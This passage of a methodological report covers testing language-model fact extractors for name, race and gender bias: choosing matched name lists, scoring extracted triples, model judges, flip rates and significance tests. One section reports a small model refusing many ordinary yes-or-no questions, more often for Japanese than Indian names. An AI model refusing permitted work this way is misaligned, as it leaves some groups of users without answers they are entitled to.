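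When Pham and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to watch for unusual names and included one example, its recall on the ambiguous names rose from 0.78 to 0.95. The example closely resembled the test items, so a general warning would probably help less. With the instruction alone, recall was 0.82.

In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) tested models on names from several languages by replacing the identifying details in English discharge summaries with invented ones in the style of each language. Most of the models had been trained on notes with American details, but the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, was used with prompting alone. The table gives recall on women's and men's names for three of the models.

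| Names | BERT, trained: women / men | Llama 8B, trained: women / men | Llama 70B, prompted: women / men |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| French | 0.90 / 0.96 | 0.87 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Mandarin | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| Hindi | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Bengali | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.79 | 0.99 / 0.99 |

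BERT, a small model from 2018, missed almost half of the Bengali names and none of the British ones. The large prompted model had almost no gap by language or gender, but it flagged many words that were not identifying details. Its precision was 0.62 to 0.81 on the five non-English sets, compared with 0.99 for BERT. An extractor that made the same mistake might create entries for people who don't exist.

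Zambare and colleagues' figures suggest a small gender disparity, although they conclude that the models showed none. All six of the smaller Llama and Qwen models had recall 0.03 to 0.06 lower on women's names than on men's in both the British and French sets. One of them missed 10% of British women's names and 5% of British men's, so it would leave out women twice as often.

Large models now recognize ordinary names much better than before, and the old gaps by language have almost disappeared in them. The gaps remain in small models trained on a narrow range of names, which hospitals may still prefer because they take little computing power to run on the hospitals' own computers. In Zambare and colleagues' speed test, BERT processed 2,048 words per second and Llama 70B processed 10.

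More varied training names can fix much of this. Zambare and colleagues retrained BERT on notes with details from every language variant except the one they were testing. Its recall across all identifying details in the Bengali notes rose from 0.75 to 0.995. Xiao and colleagues reduced NeuroNER's racial gap from 0.044 to 0.019 by training it on diverse names in clinical notes, while training on popular names increased the gap to 0.065.

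None of these studies tested whether a model extracts facts about the people it recognises. A model could recognise Ada Obi's name and still leave out her job, so an extraction test has to score the triples as well.

### What else a name carries

If an extractor does worse on "Lakisha" than on "Emily", race is only one possible reason. The two names also differ in how often they appear in text, how a model splits them into tokens, when they were popular and which social class people associate with them.

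Common names appear in many more of a model's training sentences than rare names do, so the model may handle them better. Name frequency is hard to separate from race in the United States, where Xiao and colleagues found that all of the most popular names were White-associated. Researchers usually control for this by choosing names of similar frequency for each group.

In a hypothetical example, lists A and B each contain 100 names, and the tester has measured the extractor's recall on texts that use them.

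| | List A: names | List A: recall | List B: names | List B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common names | 80 | 0.96 | 30 | 0.94 |
| Rare names | 20 | 0.84 | 70 | 0.82 |

Overall recall is

A: 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.94

B: 0.3 × 0.94 + 0.7 × 0.82 = 0.86

The gap in recall between lists A and B is 0.08. If the tester instead draws 20 common and 20 rare names from each list, recall is 0.90 for A and 0.88 for B, and the gap shrinks to 0.02. Most of the original gap came from list B having more rare names. If the full lists reflect the names people really have, the 0.08 still measures how much lower recall is for group B, so the tester should report both gaps.

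Matching names by frequency may be impossible for some groups. Mansfield and colleagues couldn't find enough Asian names as common as their Black and Hispanic names, so they compared Asian names only with White ones. Their other matched set had 1,000 White names but only 20 Black ones. A significance test found no difference in frequency between the two, but with only 20 Black names it could have missed a sizeable one.

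Name frequency figures can also be misleading. Developers rarely publish their training text, so researchers use census counts or search results. A search for "Jordan" mostly counts mentions of the country, and many results for the surname "Versache" are probably misspellings of the fashion brand. It would be better to count only the uses of a word as a person's name in a large annotated text collection.

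**Number of tokens.** Language models read text in pieces called tokens, and the program that splits the text, called a tokenizer, may turn a name into one token or several. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) give the example of "Emily", which can be a single token, and "Emilee", which may be split into two. They checked nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter file against the tokenizers of 12 models. Among 7,469 fairly common names with a clear link to a group, 65% of White men's names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12% of Black women's. Differences by race and gender remained after they adjusted for the names' frequency and length.

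It is less clear how much this affects a model's output. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tested 686 names in multiple-choice questions about social situations. For each name, they recorded which words in a wrong answer made the model BERT more likely to choose it. These patterns differed between names with different numbers of tokens, even within one race and gender. They usually also differed between races and genders when the number of tokens was the same. Nayeem and Rafiei found that, in newer small models, single-token and split names produced different internal associations with qualities such as competence. But Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, found that token count made little difference when small open models chose which of two names fitted a sentence.

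None of the three tested extraction, but matching names on token count is easy enough to be worth doing. The tester has to use the tokenizer of the model under test, because "Nancy" is one token in BERT and two in GPT-2. Nayeem and Rafiei's pairing method is also worth copying. They compared split and single-token names within the same group, pairing names similar in frequency, length, spelling and strength of association with the group. A tester could pair names across groups in the same way and also match them on token count.

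Names go in and out of fashion, so they suggest a person's age. The White and Black names that Mishra and colleagues used came partly from Massachusetts births between 1974 and 1979, while their Muslim and Hispanic names came from a different source, so a gap in results between the lists could partly reflect age. To control for this, researchers can draw every list from the same decade of births. The decade should also suit the text, since a name that became popular in the 2010s would be odd in a report about someone's retirement.

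To measure the effect of birth cohort alone, a tester can adapt a design from Bhetwal and colleagues. They paired names of the same gender, one popular in the 1980s and the other in the 2010s, and asked models which name fitted a sentence such as "_ just celebrated a 45th birthday". The older name is a sensible guess for that sentence, so choosing it doesn't always show bias. An extraction test would state the same facts for both names, so any consistent difference in the results would be an error.

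**Social class.** Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, showed that names can signal race and class together. According to *Black Names Aren't That Simple*, in the sociology magazine Contexts, Gaddis used New York birth records from 1994 to 2012, which include the mother's race and education, and then surveyed people about the race they associated with each name. People were less likely to perceive a name as Black if it was common among highly educated Black mothers' choices (such as Jalen or Nia) than among those of less educated Black mothers (such as DaShawn or Tanisha).

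A tester can use such records to match lists on mothers' education, but if the Black names come only from highly educated families, they may signal race too weakly to produce an effect. It is better to include names from both ends of the education range in each group and report their results separately. If the extractor does worse on Tanisha but not on Nia, the tester will know that the result doesn't hold for Black names in general, but not whether class or a stronger racial signal is responsible.

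Some names, such as May and Jordan, have another meaning in English. Mansfield and colleagues found that the tools missed 42% of these names and 24% of other names. Even among names with other meanings, the tools missed "Egypt", a Black-associated name, more often than "Georgia", a White-associated one. Xiao and colleagues compared small sets of White, Black and Asian first names that all had other meanings, such as Faith, Kenya and Long, and most tools ranked the three groups much as before. Double meanings therefore explain why tools miss certain names, but they probably don't explain the whole racial gap.

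Researchers can control for ambiguous names by checking every name against a dictionary and a list of places, then either removing the matches or including equally many in each group. Removing them hides errors that affect people called Blessing or Egypt, so these names should be tested separately. Very short names need the same treatment, because the Asian names missed most often by the tools in Mansfield and colleagues' study were nearly all two letters long, such as My, In and Do.

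### How many names to use

When a list of names is short, a single odd name can distort the group's score. Mishra and colleagues had 15 or 16 names per group, so one name that a model never recognises lowers its group's score by more than six percentage points. Combining the names into 217 million sentences did not increase the number of names. A tester who wants to draw conclusions about a group should use as many names as the matching allows and check whether a few of them account for the result.

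The tester also has to decide whether to count each name or each person equally. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) cite a study of a century of first names in Israel in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, where the most frequent 3% of names covered 91% of the population. A score that counts every name once would mostly reflect rare names. To estimate how many people an extractor fails, the tester should weight names by the number of people who have them, as Mehrabi and colleagues did.

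Full names are usually better than first names alone, because biographies and news reports normally use them. Mansfield and colleagues' tools missed between 7% and 13% of the full names of members of the US Congress, compared with 25% to 37% of the first names in the New York set. Some of that difference may be due to the members' fame. A surname is also a second marker and may conflict with the first name, as in "Emily Obi". The tester can choose surnames that match the first names, or keep one surname throughout to measure only the effect of the first name.

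### Whether a name is good evidence of a group

Gautam and colleagues argue that researchers rely on names too readily. What a name signals depends on place and time. Nicola and Andrea are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany, and South Indian names often indicate caste. In Germany, people associate the name Kevin with a lower social class. People also change their names, and some deliberately choose one that doesn't indicate a category. In one survey that Gautam and colleagues cite, half of the gender-nonconforming people who had changed their names chose a gender-neutral one.

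Lists of names can also reduce a group to a stereotype. Researchers want a clear signal, so they keep only the most distinctive names. Mansfield and colleagues kept a name only if more than 75% of the people with it reported the same race or ethnicity. No names in their mortgage data met this standard for Indigenous or multiracial people, so that part of the test excluded both groups. Lists of distinctive names also leave out the many Black Americans whose names are common among White Americans. A result for "Black names" may therefore apply only to people with names like Lakisha and Jamal.

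The usual defense of distinctive names is that they are the right thing to test when the harm comes from how others perceive them. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Gautam and colleagues partly agree with this defense, saying that names may be a more valid measure of perceived group than of identity. Class could still be the cause of the harm, although Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring it from the names.

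This reply works for some extraction errors but not others. Distinctive names are suitable for testing whether a model makes stereotyped guesses, such as "nurse" for Ada and "doctor" for Adam, if the model can infer the group from the name. Dasanaike's results with voter files show that language models often can. The tester can confirm this by asking the model, in a separate prompt, which group each name suggests.

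A tool that misses the Vietnamese name An because it looks like the English article is responding to spelling, not ethnicity. To measure how many records are lost to such errors, the list of test names should contain the names that members of the group have, in realistic proportions. A list for Black Americans should include Nia and Jalen as well as Tanisha and DaShawn, along with names that Black and White Americans share.

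## Scoring the output and separating a group effect from noise

Suppose an extractor returns Ada Obi's job from a biography but misses Adam Obi's in the matching variant. The name may be the cause, but the scoring program may also have marked a correct answer as missing, or the extractor may occasionally miss that job regardless of the name. A tester has to rule out the last two explanations before calling the difference a marker effect.

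### Matching extracted triples to the gold annotation

Scoring starts by pairing extracted triples with gold ones. The method in *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025) compares the spelling of every extracted triple with that of every gold triple. It then finds the set of pairs with the highest total similarity, using each triple only once, which prevents an extractor from getting credit twice for repeating a fact. A language model then decides whether the two triples in each pair mean the same thing.

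There are three common ways to make that decision. Suppose the gold triple is (Ada Obi, employer, Brackwell Pumps) and the extractor returns (Obi Ada, works for, Brackwell Pumps Ltd).

- Exact matching accepts only identical text, so it rejects this triple.
- Normalised matching first removes differences that don't matter, such as capitals, punctuation and "Ltd", and treats "works for" as "employer". It accepts the triple only if its rules also cover reversed names.
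- A model judge reads both triples and decides whether they state the same fact.

Strict matching lowers scores more for triples than for single names. *LLM-based Zero-shot Triple Extraction for Automated Ontology Generation from Software Engineering Standards* (2025) notes that an error in the subject, relation or object makes the whole triple a miss.

Exact matching can reject most correct answers. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of facts that models have memorised, scored answers about people's spouses. Exact matching accepted 669 answers, and a model judge accepted another 2,887. Human checkers reviewed a sample of 135 of those extra answers and found 129 correct, so exact matching recognised only about a fifth of the correct answers. The loss is probably smaller in extraction, where a model can copy names from the text.

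These rejections can fall unevenly on different groups. An extractor may drop the accents from a Vietnamese name, put a Hungarian surname last or change "Mohammed" to the more common "Muhammad", while it copies "Emily Clark" unchanged. Suppose it finds 90% of the facts about both groups, but respells 2% of the names in group A and 12% of those in group B. Exact matching then gives

A: 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.88

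B: 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.79

The gap of 0.09 comes entirely from the spelling of names. It doesn't matter if a later step links both spellings to the same person in the database, but otherwise the fact ends up under a new entry. It is therefore best to record respelled names separately from full successes and missing facts.

Accepting names that are similar enough doesn't solve the problem. "Mohammed" and "Muhammad" differ in two letters out of eight, a similarity of 0.75. "Wang Li" and "Wang Lu" may be two different people, but they differ in only one character out of seven, a similarity of 0.86. Any threshold low enough to accept the first pair also accepts the second. *Through the Fairness Lens* (Shahbazi, Danevski and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 programs that match records of the same person or thing across databases, and found that matching could be unfair when names were more alike in one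 group than in another. In an extraction test, a lenient matcher could mark a fact about Wang Li as correctly extracted when the extractor had assigned it to Wang Lu.

A tester who writes contrastive cases can avoid most of this by listing in advance the acceptable forms of every name, with and without accents and in either order. The tester should be equally lenient with names from every group.

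Checks for invented facts can have the same bias. *TextMine* (Zhou, Solmaz and colleagues, 2025) extracted triples from reports on landmine clearance and counted a triple as invented if its subject and object did not appear word for word in the report after normalisation, or if its relation was not in the schema. This rule would treat a respelled name as an invention. It would also miss some real inventions. For example, (Ada Obi, place of birth, Leeds) would pass if the text mentioned both Ada Obi and Leeds but not where she was born.

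### Using a model as the judge

A model judge can handle variant spellings if its instructions mention them. The guidelines for human judges in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) accept "different but correct ways of writing a name", and a tester can give a model the same rule. But the names may also affect the model's judgments. The simplest protection is to check the name first, then replace it with PERSON in both triples before passing them to the judge.

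The order of the answers can also affect a judge. Zhou and colleagues asked models to rank the output of five extractors and compared the rankings with scores based on human annotation. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of only 0.4 with those scores. A prompt with explicit criteria raised it to 0.9, and shuffling the answers as well raised it to 1.0. Shuffling didn't help two Llama models, whose correlations stayed at 0.4 or below. These correlations are rough because there were only five extractors to rank, but shuffling is easy enough to be worth doing anyway.

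Researchers usually validate a judge on a small sample of human decisions. *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* used 150 pairs of triples, and Tan and colleagues also checked their judge against people. But if 150 pairs are split equally among five groups, each group has only 30, and a judge that makes no mistakes on those 30 could still have a true error rate of nearly 10% for that group.

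Some measures of agreement can hide a judge's errors. *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction* (2025) counts a judge as right when it reports the same number of correct relations, and the same total, as a human. A judge that accepts one wrong triple and rejects one right triple would still match the human's counts. Overall accuracy is also uninformative when most comparisons are easy. If two lists contain the same 1,000 people, only 1,000 of the million possible pairs are matches, so a program that never finds a match is 99.9% accurate. Shahbazi and colleagues found that each group's recall and precision were the measures most likely to reveal unfair matching, and these measures also suit evaluating a judge.

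Tan and colleagues scored their results at more than one level of strictness, which also helps check for fairness. If a gap between groups appears under strict matching but disappears under lenient matching, the tester should read the triples that the two methods score differently before attributing the gap to the extractor.

### Counting refusals and other errors separately

Refusals need to be counted separately from omissions, wrong relations and invented facts. An extractor may refuse to process a text or return output the scoring program can't read. In either case, every fact in that text is lost.

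Counting refusals as wrong answers can create a large accuracy gap between groups, even when the answers a model does give are about equally accurate for each. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone who will "probably" be at a party "might" be there, and varied the names. DeepSeek-R1 7B, a small model, refused 46% of the questions with Indian names and 87% of those with Japanese names. When it did answer, its accuracy was between 51% and 57% for every nationality. With refusals counted as wrong, its overall accuracy differed by about 21 percentage points between the Indian and Japanese names.

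The model was close to guessing for everyone, so its lower overall score for Japanese people reflected how often it answered, not worse reasoning. Some of its refusals may have been answers in the wrong format, because Hasan and colleagues looked only at the start of each answer and counted anything other than yes or no as uncertain. They had also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning. The model was an outlier. For 23 of the 29 models, accuracy with names of any nationality stayed within 4.7 points of accuracy with the letters X and Y.

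The following invented results, for 1,000 gold triples in each variant, show how to separate refusals from other errors in an extraction test.

| | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly extracted | 880 | 840 |
| Omitted from an answer | 60 | 55 |
| Given the wrong relation | 40 | 35 |
| Lost to refusals | 20 | 70 |
| Invented triples (not in the gold annotation) | 15 | 14 |

Recall is 88% for A and 84% for B. Among the texts that the extractor processed, recall is 90% for both, so refusals explain the whole gap. Precision is 94% for both and doesn't reveal the problem, because a refused text adds no false triples. Rewording the prompt or sending refused texts to another model might fix this extractor, but training it to extract triples more accurately would not.

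The tester should report recall over all texts and recall over only the texts the extractor processed. The first measures what the database loses. The second helps to explain the loss, but it can mislead if the extractor refuses harder texts in one variant than in the other. Comparing only the cases in which the extractor processed both variants avoids this problem.

### Flip rate and direction

Take a set of contrastive test cases with one gold triple each. Let n be the number of cases, b the number in which the extractor finds the triple only in variant A, and c the number in which it finds it only in variant B. Then

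Flip rate = (b + c) / n

Recall difference = (b − c) / n

The flip rate measures how often the output changes. The recall difference measures whether the changes favour one variant.

Suppose a tester runs 400 cases, and the extractor finds the triple only in variant A 36 times and only in variant B 18 times. The flip rate is 54/400, or 13.5%. The recall difference is 18/400, or 4.5 percentage points in favour of A. Its 95% confidence interval is

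4.5 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = 4.5 ± 3.6

or about 0.9 to 8.1 points.

McNemar's test is the usual way to check whether such a difference could be chance. It uses only the flips. If the marker had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 18² / 54 = 6.0

which gives a p-value of about 0.014. In other words, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.4% of the time if the marker made no difference. When there are fewer than about 25 flips, an exact binomial test is safer.

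Now suppose the tester repeats the experiment with two names from the same group. The extractor finds the triple only with the first name 30 times and only with the second name 24 times. The flip rate is again 13.5%, but the difference is only 1.5 points, the statistic is 0.67 and p is about 0.41, so the flips have no clear direction.

Flip rates alone would mislead a tester in either experiment. The 13.5% flip rate in the first is not strong evidence that the extractor reacts to the group, because changing the name within a group produces just as many flips. The zero difference between the two flip rates doesn't rule out a group effect either, since recall is measurably lower for variant B.

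A marker can change the direction of flips without adding many. Suppose the extractor handles 292 of the 400 triples the same way every time and finds each of the other 108 half the time. Two runs of the same text will then differ on about 54 triples, with 27 in each direction. If a marker raises the chance of finding each of those 108 triples to 58% in variant A and lowers it to 42% in variant B, the expected split is about 36 found only in A and 19 found only in B. That is nearly two to one, although the total has risen only from 54 to 55.

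A low flip rate isn't necessarily good either, since an extractor that never returns anything has a flip rate of zero. The flip rate is still worth reporting, because a high one means that whether a person's job reaches the database depends partly on luck, even if the extractor misses jobs equally often for every group.

### Three baselines for noise

The flip rate after a change of group includes changes that would have happened anyway. Three baselines help to identify where they come from.

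| Comparison | What changes | What the flips reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated run | Nothing | Randomness in the model and the service that runs it |
| Same-group swap | One name for another from the same group | Randomness, plus sensitivity to particular names |
| Neutral insertion | Added words with no group information | Randomness, plus sensitivity to added words |
| Group swap or insertion | The group marker | All of the relevant effects above, plus any effect of the group |

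Repeated runs are necessary even at a temperature (the model's randomness setting) of zero, because a hosted model's answers can still vary. At higher temperatures, the variation can be large. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) asked six models the same 448 multiple-choice questions 20 times each at a temperature of 1. On average, Gemma 3 gave its most frequent answer in 99.65% of runs, but Llama 3 did so in only 73.4%. This implies that two runs of Llama 3 would disagree on roughly three questions in ten.

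The best baseline for a test that replaces names is a swap within the same group. For example, a test that replaces "Emily" with "Lakisha" should also replace "Emily" with "Claire". The tester should run a same-group swap for each group, because output may vary more for some groups than for others. *Prompt Fairness* (Zhong, Teku and Tandon, 2025) measures the variation within a group separately from the difference between groups. In its test of income predictions, the variation within the group was 0.28 for questions in the style of Black women and 0.04 for those in the style of White women. This is weak evidence about real people because a language model generated the styles, but measuring the two quantities separately is still useful.

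Tests that insert a label need a control that inserts a neutral phrase of the same length in the same place. If the test version reads "Ada Obi, a Black woman, works as an engineer", the control could read "Ada Obi, a survey respondent, works as an engineer". No phrase is perfectly neutral, so it is better to use several.

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) is a good model for such a design, although it studied triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency, rather than extraction. Young and Matthews built short patient descriptions from the records of a Boston hospital and added invented first names because the records had none. Five language models rated each patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. In 9,346 pairs, the two versions of a description differed only in the patient's gender and first name, and both names came from a list for the patient's race.

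Young and Matthews report the flip rate and the ratio between flips that made the woman less urgent and flips that made the man less urgent. The net difference in the table follows from those two figures. The last column gives the flip rate after they removed the patient's name, age and gender from both versions.

| Model | Flip rate | Women/men ratio | Net difference against women (points) | Flip rate, details removed |
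|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 | 63.5% |

DeepSeek and Mistral had nearly the same flip rate, but only DeepSeek clearly rated women as less urgent. Nemotron's flip rate was more than three times DeepSeek's, but its net difference was smaller and slightly disadvantaged men. Ranking these models by flip rate would put DeepSeek, which had the strongest bias against women, in the middle.

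Replacing a name with another from the same group, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", changed 9.9% of DeepSeek's ratings, almost equally in both directions (a ratio of 1.02). Changing the gender but keeping the name changed 11.0%, with a ratio of 1.57. So gender probably didn't cause most of the flips in the main test, but it did affect their direction.

To measure randomness, Young and Matthews ran 499 descriptions through Gemini twice, and only two ratings changed (0.4%). They conclude that the effects in the study reflect differences in the text rather than noise. That may be true of Gemini, but the last column of the table suggests otherwise for some other models. Once the name, age, gender and pronouns are removed, the two versions of a description should be identical, so comparing them amounts to a repeated run. DeepSeek still changed 11.9% of its ratings, and Mistral changed 13.5%. If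 the texts were identical, nearly all of DeepSeek's flips in the main test could be random, but its ratio of 2.15 would still be good evidence of bias, because the ratio fell to 1.00 when the details were removed.

Baselines also have to use the same prompt and the same service as the main test. Asking DeepSeek to reason step by step raised its flip rate from 12.0% to 57.5%. Young and Matthews ran Gemini's main test through one company's service, but used another company's for the repeated runs and for the tests that changed only the name or only the gender. The change of service may partly explain why changing only the gender gave a flip rate of 19.2%, higher than the 11.7% for changing gender and name together.

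If names are assigned to the two versions at random, the same-group swap should favour neither version, and the tester can compare the group effect with zero. If version A is always the original text and version B is always edited, editing alone might lower recall, so the tester should subtract the difference found in the same-group swap from the difference found in the main experiment. In the invented example, 4.5 minus 1.5 leaves 3.0 points, with an interval of roughly −2.1 to 8.1 if the two experiments are independent. Because this interval includes zero, the result is no longer clear evidence of a group effect, which is a good reason to randomise.

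### Cases that are not independent

The interval and p-value in the example assume 400 independent cases. If the tester made them by putting 10 pairs of names into each of 40 seed texts, they are not independent, because one awkward sentence can produce the same flip ten times. A common correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of cases per text and ρ is the correlation between results from the same text. With m = 10 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times as large. The interval widens to between −0.4 and 9.4 points, and p rises from 0.014 to about 0.08.

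Names create the same problem. Young and Matthews drew first names from lists of 20 for each combination of gender and race, so each woman's name appeared in more than 100 pairs on average. They calculated confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the results to see how much the estimate varies. But they sampled individual pairs, as if every pair had its own names, so the intervals are too narrow if a model reacts oddly to a few names.

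It is better to resample whole seed texts and whole names, or to use a statistical model with a separate term for each text and each name. A quick check is to remove one name or text at a time and see whether the result holds.

### Testing many groups and relations

A test of 30 subgroups on five relations produces 150 comparisons. Even if the extractor treats everyone equally, about seven or eight of them will have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, so a tester who reports only those will be reporting biases that don't exist.

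The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Young and Matthews made 20 comparisons between models, so they required a p-value below 0.0025 instead of 0.05. Seventeen comparisons met the usual threshold and 13 met the stricter one. The invented result with p = 0.014 would remain significant after correction for three tests but not for four.

With 150 tests, Bonferroni is so strict that it would miss many real differences. One alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported differences that are false. This suits a broad search whose findings the tester will check again on new cases. Firm conclusions should come only from the few comparisons chosen in advance.

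Writing the plan down before the test makes it harder to choose the most striking result afterwards. Young and Matthews registered their hypotheses and thresholds in advance. They disclosed that they changed one hypothesis after seeing results from two models, so readers can treat that part with more caution.

### How many cases a test needs

The number of cases depends on the flip rate as well as on the size of the difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% threshold, a good approximation is

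n ≈ 7.85 × flip rate / d²

with both the flip rate and d written as proportions. At a flip rate of 13.5%, detecting a difference of 4.5 points takes about 520 independent cases. The invented test, with 400, had only about a 69% chance of detecting it. A difference of 2 points takes about 2,650 cases, and 1 point takes about 10,600.

Reducing noise often takes less work than writing more cases. If the flip rate were 4%, detecting a 2-point difference would take only about 785 cases. One way to reduce noise is to run each variant several times and compare average recall. The test still needs a variety of texts and names, because repeating one sentence 20 times gives a precise result only about that sentence. The tester should also report the flip rate for single runs if the finished system will process each text only once.

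### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

Suppose a small test has 60 cases. In five of them the extractor finds the triple only in variant A, and in three it finds the triple only in variant B. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.73, which does not show that the extractor is unbiased. The estimated difference is 3.3 points, with an approximate 95% interval from −5.9 to 12.5, so the result is compatible with no effect and also with an extractor that misses 12 more of every 100 facts in variant B than in variant A.

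To show that two variants get nearly equal treatment, a tester needs an equivalence test. This starts with a margin, the largest difference that would be acceptable. At the usual 5% level, the tester can claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because the method consists of two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin.)

With a margin of 3 points, even the same-group swap in the invented example fails the equivalence test. Its difference of 1.5 points was far from significant, but its 90% interval runs from about −1.5 to 4.5, which extends past the margin. If the true difference were zero and the flip rate were 13.5%, a tester would need about 1,300 independent cases for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within that margin.

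The tester can't derive the margin from statistics. If a directory is meant to list the jobs of 100,000 women, a 3-percentage-point loss leaves out 3,000 of them, and whether that is tolerable depends on what people use the directory for. The tester should set the margin before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to choose one that the extractor meets, and should preferably do so with people from the affected groups.

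The margin also has to apply to the right measure. Young and Matthews allowed a gap of up to 5 points between women and men in the share of patients rated 1 or 2. DeepSeek's gap was 2.4 points, within the limit, although it rated women as less urgent more than twice as often as it did men. The measure includes only changes that cross the line between 2 and 3. Similarly, in extraction, a margin on overall recall could hide a large loss in one relation.

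### Ratios that break down when outcomes are rare

Some fairness measures divide one group's rate by another's, and these ratios become unstable when the outcome is rare. Suppose an extractor invents a job in 4 of 1,000 texts about women and 1 of 1,000 texts about men. The ratio is 4, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 36. Without the single error about a man, the ratio would be infinite. The difference between the two rates is only 0.3 percentage points.

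Boufaied and colleagues calculated differential fairness, a measure based on the largest ratio between any two subgroups' chances of the same outcome, for six models on two sets of questions. One set combined race with gender, and the other combined race with social class. Each set had one version with enough information to answer and one without. Of the 24 results, 13 were unbounded because at least one subgroup never received the favourable answer while another did.

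A few answers can completely change the measure. When the questions about race and gender didn't give enough information to answer them, the right response was "unknown". Claude Sonnet 4 always gave that response and got a perfect score of zero. GPT-4o's accuracy rounded to 100%, but a few wrong answers made its score unbounded.

Boufaied and colleagues also used a measure based on differences, and it never exceeded 0.03. That isn't good evidence of fairness either, because the measure multiplies each subgroup's difference from the average by the subgroup's share of the data, so small subgroups can hardly affect it. The questions on race and gender combine 15 racial or ethnic labels with two genders. If all 30 combinations were equally common, the measure could not exceed 0.033 however badly a model treated one of them.

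Even with plenty of data, the ratio between two groups depends on whether the tester compares the facts found or the facts missed. If recall is 95% for men and 90% for women, women's recall is 0.95 times men's, but the extractor misses women's facts twice as often. Both ratios are correct, but readers need the underlying rates to interpret them. A tester should report the counts for each group and the difference between the rates, with an interval, and add a ratio only when both groups have enough errors to make it stable.

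## What tests of language-model extractors have found

Researchers have rarely tested whether language models extract facts equally well for different groups of people. In the two closest studies, models labelled sentences or event reports rather than producing full triples. Two other studies covered attributing quotations and summarising medical research, related tasks in which a model can also leave people out.

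### Race and gender in clinical sentences

*Large language models to identify social determinants of health* (Guevara, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested models that read clinical notes for patients' social circumstances, which hospitals rarely record in structured form. The models labelled each sentence with any of six topics it mentioned: employment, housing, transport, parental status, relationships and social support. A second task covered only adverse circumstances, such as unemployment or having no one to help. The best model identified 45 of 48 patients whose notes mentioned an adverse circumstance, while the hospital's diagnostic codes identified one.

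The researchers couldn't use these notes to test whether extraction worked equally well for everyone, because the main test set included only eight Black patients and one Hispanic patient. Privacy rules also kept them from giving real notes to ChatGPT. So they used sentences written by GPT-3.5 and had GPT-4 insert a race or ethnicity, a gender, or both. For example, "widower" became "Hispanic widower". After checking the edited sentences by hand, they counted how often a model's labels differed between the original and edited versions. They compared ChatGPT with Flan-T5, a smaller model they had trained for the task.

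| Task | Sentence pairs | ChatGPT: labels changed | Trained Flan-T5: labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any social circumstance | 419 | 21.5% | 14.3% |
| Adverse circumstances only | 253 | 18.2% | 9.9% |

These figures don't establish Guevara and colleagues' suggestion that the trained models are less biased. They describe no test that inserted a neutral word or ran the same sentence twice. ChatGPT might have changed almost as many labels if GPT-4 had inserted "local" instead of "Hispanic", or if ChatGPT had been given the same sentence twice. Flan-T5 may change its labels less often whatever words are added. A changed label also isn't always a worse one, because the count includes changes that corrected a mistake.

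ChatGPT may have changed many of its labels because the sentences were already hard to label. On the first task, it changed its labels for 27 of 48 sentences about social support (56%). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also had their lowest F1 on social support, between 0.49 and 0.61.

Comparing female with male descriptors is more informative, because both add words to the sentence. On the first task, ChatGPT changed its labels significantly more often after a female descriptor (p = 0.01). No other comparison between descriptors was significant for either model. But GPT-4 gave each sentence only one descriptor, so the 177 sentences with a female descriptor and the 168 with a male one also differed in content. A sentence about a widower, for instance, could hardly be given a female descriptor. The study also seems to have made eight such comparisons (two models, two tasks, and race and gender), so a Bonferroni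 correction would require a p-value below about 0.006. Writing a female and a male version of every sentence would have given much stronger evidence with little extra work.

The test was also poorly suited to finding omissions. The list of labels had no "none of these" option, so ChatGPT had no direct way to mark a sentence as containing nothing relevant.

### Why later clinical studies say little about groups

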